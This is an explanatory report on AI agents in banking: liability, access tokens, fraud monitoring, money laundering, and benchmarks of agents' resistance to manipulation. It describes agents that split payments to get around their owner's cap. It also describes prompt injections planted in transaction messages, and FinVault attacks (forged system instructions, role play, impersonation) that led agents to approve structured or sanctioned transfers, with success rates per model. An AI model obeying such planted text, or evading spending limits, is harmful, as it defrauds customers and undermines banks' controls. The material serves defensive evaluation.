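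Dividing losses according to what each party controls seems better than placing every loss on one party. The provider would pay when its agent breaks a recorded limit, the bank when it ignores a limit it received or lets a thief into the account, and the user when the agent makes a poor choice within the limits. When an agent is deceived, Britain could add the provider to its existing scheme, which divides the loss between the two banks. Today the banks would each pay £450 of a £900 invoice, if the scheme applied at all. Adding the provider as an equal third would reduce each share to £300. All of this depends on a record of the limits that every party accepts, so the six banks' audit trail would have to come first.

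### How a bank can let an agent in

The simplest improvement is to stop agents using passwords. In a limited-access connection, the customer logs in on the bank's own page and approves specific permissions, and the bank gives the agent a token limited to those permissions. A read-only token lets the agent see balances but not move money, and the customer can cancel it without changing their password. Most large American banks already allow this or are moving towards it, according to Mills, and budgeting apps such as Quicken have long had such access.

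Read-only access still carries some risk. Anyone can send a customer a tiny payment with a message attached, and an agent that reads the transaction list also reads the message. If the message contains a planted instruction, the agent cannot move money at that bank, but it might act on the instruction elsewhere, such as in the customer's email or crypto wallet.

With agent identification, the bank can see which software has connected. The agent signs its web requests under both Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Web Bot Auth, a method from the internet company Cloudflare that American Express (2025) is adopting. Visa and Mastercard are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026).

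These schemes identify honest agents. A thief's software will leave its requests unsigned and imitate a human user. A thief could also connect a stolen login to a well-known agent, whose signature would be valid. Identification therefore helps most if the bank refuses unsigned software and ties each agent to a customer who approved it through the bank.

Behavioural monitoring has to change too. An opinion article in American Banker argues that agents destroy the signals that fraud systems rely on, such as a meaningful internet address. Paying a bill in two seconds at 3 a.m. looks suspicious for a person but is ordinary for an agent. Payment Expert (2026) reports a specialist's advice to monitor the whole session, including when a human last took part and whether the agent's authority is still valid. The payments themselves may be a better guide than typing patterns. If an agent has paid the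 same five companies every month, a first payment to a new account is worth checking, whether the cause is an overreaching agent, a doctored bill or a thief.

For such payments, the bank can ask the customer to confirm. A threshold based only on size would catch a thief who empties the account but miss most of the invoices in Abbasova's example, so the bank should also ask when the recipient is new or the running total is high. The request must show the real recipient and amount, and the agent must not be able to answer it. If the agent can read the customer's messages, a code sent by text or email gives no protection, so a fingerprint check on the customer's phone is safer. The customer may still approve a convincing fraudulent bill, but in Britain the refund scheme would then apply, because the fraudster would have deceived a person.

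## Money-laundering patterns and the FinVault tests

A payment can have its owner's full consent and still be illegal, because the money may come from a crime. Banks and crypto exchanges therefore have to check where money comes from and where it goes, as well as who approved the payment. Agents make these checks harder. A criminal can use an agent to move stolen money through many accounts, and a dishonest customer can talk a bank's agent into approving a transfer it should have stopped. An honest agent that makes hundreds of small payments can also look like a launderer. Researchers have measured how often people can deceive a bank's agent, but most published work on criminals' agents is prediction.

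### Criminals with agents

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering. According to Business Standard, FATF's *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes* warns that agents could carry out layering and integration by themselves, for example by operating millions of money-mule accounts. The scan covers both current and potential risks, and The Riffle, a newsletter, lists laundering by agents without human intervention among the future ones.

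National authorities have passed the warning on to businesses they supervise. The Isle of Man's gambling regulator did so in January 2026, in *FATF release AI and Deepfake Horizon Scan* (2026), and said the aim was to raise awareness. Singapore's Ministry of Law told dealers in precious stones and metals about it in March, in *FATF Publications* (2026).

The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime brings together public authorities, banks and charities. The report of its October summit, *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), says that criminals already "rent fraud kits, laundering services, and AI agents". The report's summary gives no example of an agent laundering money, and there seems to be no confirmed public case of an agent doing so on its own.

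That is only weak evidence that it isn't happening, because an agent's transfers look much like those of any other program. But launderers may not need a language model, since a short script can split $100,000 into twelve transfers. Getting accounts in other people's names is harder, and GCFFC says AI already helps with this by defeating banks' identity checks on new customers. An agent might also handle setbacks better than a script, for example by rerouting money after a bank freezes one account or writing a plausible answer when a bank asks about a payment. *Anti-Money Laundering Watchdog FATF Targets Scam Compounds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that FATF's most recent proposals, from November, concern scam compounds. These are sites where criminal groups make large numbers of people work on fraud, so human labour evidently remains important to this kind of crime.

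### Talking a bank's agent into a transfer

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a dishonest user could get a financial company's agent to break its rules. It used 31 simulated workplaces for tasks such as loan approval, the review of international transfers, and identity checks at a crypto exchange. Each has a working database that the agent can read and change. The 963 test cases include 856 attacks, which apply eight techniques to each of 107 weak points, and 107 honest requests.

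An attack succeeds only if the agent does something prohibited, such as recording approval of a loan above the customer's limit. Agreeing in conversation is not enough. For the 13 weak points that involve leaks, an attack succeeds if the agent reveals private information.

In one scenario, the agent reviews transfers sent through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. It has five weak points:

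- sending money despite a match on a sanctions list
- splitting $50,000 into ten transfers of $5,000 to avoid an automatic report
- paying when the trade documents contradict each other
- removing the sender's details from the payment message
- choosing an intermediary bank that avoids the usual screening

Yang and colleagues report a 100% success rate for an attack that presented a request to split a transfer as a system test. The agent had a tool for splitting transfers and a setting for overriding the sanctions check. A real bank could withhold both, or require an employee's approval to use them. It could also have ordinary software add up related transfers before sending any of them.

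The eight techniques include forged system instructions, role play, gradually escalating requests, impersonation of an authority and emotional pressure. The table shows attack success rates in two groups of scenarios and overall. The last column gives the share of weak points where at least one of the eight techniques worked.

| Model | Compliance and anti-money-laundering | Payment and settlement | All scenarios | Weak points breached |
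|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 52.1% | 41.1% | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 44.3% | 36.6% | 42.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 34.8% | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 36.5% | 41.1% | 35.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 34.9% | 21.4% | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.1% | 17.9% | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Gemini Flash Preview | 32.8% | 31.2% | 23.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 24.5% | 8.9% | 16.5% | 41.1% |
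| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.1% | 6.2% | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.5% | 8.9% | 6.7% | 26.2% |

The last column matters most for a bank whose attackers can keep trying. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted more than 93% of the attacks, but at least one technique worked on 28 of the 107 weak points. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded slightly more often, but at only 22 weak points. Yang and colleagues think the Claude models did well because they separate the system's instructions from the user's more strictly and ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. However, the main results do not include how often each agent refused honest requests, and an agent that refused everything would score perfectly.

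The group names are misleading. In the detailed list of scenarios, the anti-money-laundering group includes tax planning, environmental ratings and insurance sales, while the review of SWIFT transfers is in the securities group and the analysis of suspicious transactions is under credit. The percentages appear to follow this list, since 100 of the group's 192 attacks is 52.1%. The range from 11.5% to 52.1% therefore measures how well agents follow compliance rules in general, and is weak evidence about laundering in particular.

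Yang and colleagues also conclude that attacks adapted to finance work better than technical ones, but the figure they cite is for role play, which they class as a general technique. Against Qwen3-Max, impersonating an authority worked 43.9% of the time and emotional pressure 53.3%, compared with 64.5% for forged instructions.

### Filters that stop honest customers

A company can put a second model in front of the agent to detect attacks. Yang and colleagues tested three of these defence models.

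| Defence model | Attacks detected | False alarms on honest requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.1% |

Llama Guard 3 did worse than chance, flagging honest requests more often than attacks. Llama Guard 4 detected the most attacks, but it would give a bank that handled 10,000 honest requests a day about 3,000 false alarms. The two Llama models used general safety categories, such as privacy and non-violent crime, which may explain why they did so badly on bank rules. GPT-OSS-Safeguard used a policy written for finance and still missed nearly four-fifths of the attacks.

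### Newer models and money mules

All ten models in *FinVault* date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may resist these attacks better, though newer evidence is not very encouraging. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four models as customer-service agents at a simulated bank, with 17 tools and 698 internal policy documents. A language model played the dishonest caller in 107 attacks. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, handling 64.5% of them safely, and gpt-oss-120b did worst, at 49.5%.

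Nine of the attacks involved money mules, and these were the hardest for every model. Nemotron-3 Ultra handled two of them safely, and each of the other models handled only one. Each model handled six to eight of nine prompt injections safely. The text planted in a prompt injection often looks odd, whereas a mule's transfer can look routine unless the agent remembers what the caller said earlier. For example, a caller might ask to move money between two accounts in their own name, which would be acceptable if they had not already admitted that the money is somebody else's payroll.

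These results are preliminary. Pai and Xian ran each attack once, and another language model graded the conversations. An agent could fail by giving the wrong reason when it passed the case to a person, so a failure does not always mean that money moved. Pai and Xian have not yet tested the agents with honest customers. They also gave the agents the relevant policy documents, and when Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find these itself, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. The comparison includes no model from Anthropic and only an open-weight one from OpenAI, so it does not show what the strongest models can do.

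The attacker in both studies is the person talking to the agent. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) also covers finance agents with an innocent user and an attacker who relies on planted text.

### Who is the customer?

Before a bank opens an account, it checks the customer's identity, finds out who ultimately owns the money, and asks what kind of payments to expect. Later it compares the actual payments with those answers. These "know your customer" rules fit agents poorly because they were designed for customers who are people or companies. An agent has no passport or address. One person may run fifty agents, or share a single agent with many others. The owner can also replace the agent's model overnight, after which its payments may look different.

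Mao and colleagues point out that the "customer" could mean whoever deployed the agent, the company that provides the model, or the developer of the agent's software. They warn that launderers could exploit this ambiguity by passing money through a chain of agents until nobody can tell whose it is. They propose to divide the duties as follows:

| Party | Duty |
|---|---|
| Deployer | Prove their legal identity when they put the agent into service, and link it to the agent's digital identifier |
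| Infrastructure operator | Monitor the payments of all agents on its platform and report suspicious ones |
| Agent | None, because it is an automated process and not a regulated entity |

The proposal draws on FATF guidance, which places anti-money-laundering duties on businesses that transfer crypto assets for others. Mao and colleagues also expect the European Union's crypto regulation, MiCA, to require a licence for platforms that host agents' wallets. They want agents' payments to follow the "travel rule", under which crypto businesses include the sender's and recipient's names with transfers between them. These would presumably be the deployers' names.

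This division makes sense for agents on a commercial platform. It works less well when someone runs an open-source agent at home and holds the wallet's key, because then there is no operator. FATF and US guidance generally exempt companies that only supply software and never control customers' money. For self-run agents, the identity check has to happen where money enters or leaves the crypto system, usually at an exchange.

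A single identity check at deployment can also go out of date. If criminals do rent agents, as GCFFC says, the person who proved their identity may not be the one giving the orders. An operator could require a new check whenever control of the agent changes, but a deployer who wanted to hide the change would not report it.

### Honest agents that look like launderers

Suppose an agent buys data and computing time for a small company and makes 600 payments of $15 in a day. The total is $9,000, just under the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash. A monitoring system may flag the payments, but they aren't illegal structuring, because they are not in cash and nobody is trying to avoid a report.

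American institutions also have to report suspicious transactions, whether or not they involve cash. The threshold is usually $5,000 for banks. For most money services businesses it is $2,000, not the $5,000 that Mao and colleagues give. A bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has filed such a report, so the company might lose its account without learning that its agent's payments were the reason.

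An agent could also split a payment without any criminal purpose. If its owner caps each payment at $5,000 and a supplier sends a bill for $12,000, the agent could pay it in three payments of $4,000. That would get around the owner's limit and look like structuring to the bank. The spending policy should add up payments to the same supplier and require the owner's approval when the total exceeds the cap.

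A company can reduce the risk of false alarms by telling its bank about the agent and what it will buy. Mandates and receipts can then connect each payment to a particular order, but they do not prove that anything was delivered, because launderers can create invoices for goods that do not exist.

### From single transfers to chains

Walusimbi (2026), in *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking*, points out that no individual transaction looks abnormal in structuring, layering or transfers through mule accounts. To detect these patterns, a bank has to look at how transactions are related.

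Suppose a criminal has $45,000 spread equally over five accounts. Each account sends $9,000 to a different mule. The next day, each mule keeps $300 and forwards $8,700 to the same shell company.

| Method | What it looks for | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | Single transfers of $10,000 or more | Nothing |
| Total for each account | More than $10,000 in a week | The shell company, which receives $43,500, and a great many ordinary businesses |
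| Total across accounts | Accounts that one person controls, added together | The five original accounts, if the bank knows they belong together |
| Graph method | Chains of transfers between accounts | Five mules that each pass on 97% of what they receive to the same company within a day |

A graph method treats accounts as points and transfers as the lines between them. It can measure how many others each account is linked to and how often an account lies on the path between others. But it needs data on the whole chain. If the five mules use five different banks, no single bank can see the pattern. GCFFC says financial institutions often hold information they think they cannot share, although the law allows more sharing than they assume.

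### AMLNet

Banks cannot publish their customers' transactions, so most research uses invented ones. *AMLNet* (Huda, Foo and colleagues, 2025) simulates 195 days of Australian banking, with 1,090,173 transactions, and labels 1,745 of them (0.16%) as laundering. Its "agents" are simulated customers that follow fixed rules, not language models. Some split money into sums below a reporting threshold, pass it through two to eight layers of accounts, or spend it on property and luxury goods.

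The detector combines an isolation forest, which flags transactions that are easy to separate from the rest, with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Both use the amount, the timing and the account's position in the network. The detector caught 97% of the laundering, and 84% of its alerts were correct. That share fell to 77% without the network information and to 74% without the timing information.

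When Huda and colleagues retrained the detector on SynthAML, a separate set of synthetic Danish transactions, it caught 72% of the laundering, and 67% of its alerts were correct. These results are probably a fairer guide to its performance than the main test, because there the same researchers designed both the laundering patterns and the features that detect them. They have not tested the detector on real bank data.

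The 84% also depends on how common laundering is. On the full dataset, it implies about 320 false alarms, or 0.03% of legitimate transactions. Huda and colleagues note that at some banks only one transaction in 21,000 is laundering. In a million transactions at such a bank, the detector would catch about 46 of the 48 laundering transactions and raise roughly 300 false alarms, so only about one alert in seven would be correct.

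Even this may be optimistic, because one of the published figures is inconsistent with the others. Huda and colleagues report an "area under the curve" of 0.88, which means that the detector scores a random laundering transaction higher than a random honest one 88% of the time. If the detector catches 97% of laundering and flags only 0.03% of honest transactions, that figure should be at least 97%. This could be because they measured some results on data in which they had made laundering artificially common, since their published procedure rebalances each batch before scoring it. If the 84% comes from such data, far fewer alerts would be correct in ordinary use.

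### Agents that follow stolen money

Language-model agents can also do some of the investigator's work. In *AMLBench*, Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a few clues from each of 24 real crypto thefts and asked them to find the other transfers through which the thieves moved the money. The data contain 5.05 million transfers on the Ethereum blockchain. An agent can look up an account's payments, search for transfers by time or asset, and test whether money has been swapped, split or combined. It decides which account to examine next and when to stop.

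With GPT-6 Astra as the model, 80.8% of the transfers the agent submitted were correct, averaged over the cases. Its searches turned up 84.7% of the transfers it was supposed to find, including any it then left out of its answer. In the 2025 Bybit theft case, models whose submissions were similarly accurate differed a lot in how many of the relevant transfers they kept in their answers.

These are good results, but the cases vary greatly in difficulty. In the Uranium Finance theft, 90% of the transfers in the data are relevant, compared with only 0.7% in the Bitpoint case. An agent that submitted every transfer would therefore be 90% correct on Uranium Finance. The agent also receives an identifier for the case, so its answers may draw on training data about some of these well-known thefts. The correct answers come from money tracing done in two earlier studies, so any mistakes there would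 affect the scores.

*AMLBench* tests a different task from *AMLNet*. Its agents start from a known theft, so they don't have to find a few criminal transfers among a million honest ones. They also work on a public blockchain, where anyone can trace money from one account to the next, whereas a bank investigator usually has to ask another bank for that information.

### Why most alerts are wrong

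Laundering, like market manipulation, is rare, so false alarms can greatly outnumber real cases. If 100 of a million transfers are illicit, a detector that catches 95% of them with a false alarm rate of 1% would flag 95 illicit transfers and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

| | Transfers | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are correct, or about 1 in 106. The general formula is:

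share of alerts that are correct = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of transfers that are illicit, r is the share of illicit transfers that the detector catches, and f is the false alarm rate. Catching all 100 illicit transfers would barely help, since only 1 alert in 101 would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help far more. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

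A second check can achieve part of this. Suppose it examines only the flagged transfers, perhaps by tracing where the money went next, and dismisses 95% of the false alarms while keeping 90% of the real cases. About 500 false alarms and 86 real cases would remain, so about one alert in seven would be correct. However, the bank would miss nine or ten more illicit transfers.

Someone still has to read the remaining alerts. At ten minutes each, the original 10,094 alerts would take one person nearly a year of work. A full report to the authorities takes about two hours on average and up to 21 for a complex case, according to benchmarks cited in *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025). Danish businesses filed more than 80,000 such reports in 2023, and fewer than half received any follow-up. More agents making more small payments would add to this workload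 even if every agent were honest.

Axelsen and colleagues built a prototype in which AI agents investigate alerts and draft the reports. Fixed rules handle the checks that have definite answers, and language models explain the results. This could save a lot of time, but launderers could deceive the investigating agent with a message attached to a payment, just as they could deceive a customer's own agent. A bank could let the agent gather evidence and recommend a decision, but require a person to approve closing any alert above a certain amount. That limit should apply to the total for linked accounts, because a launderer who learned of a limit on single payments would keep each payment below it.
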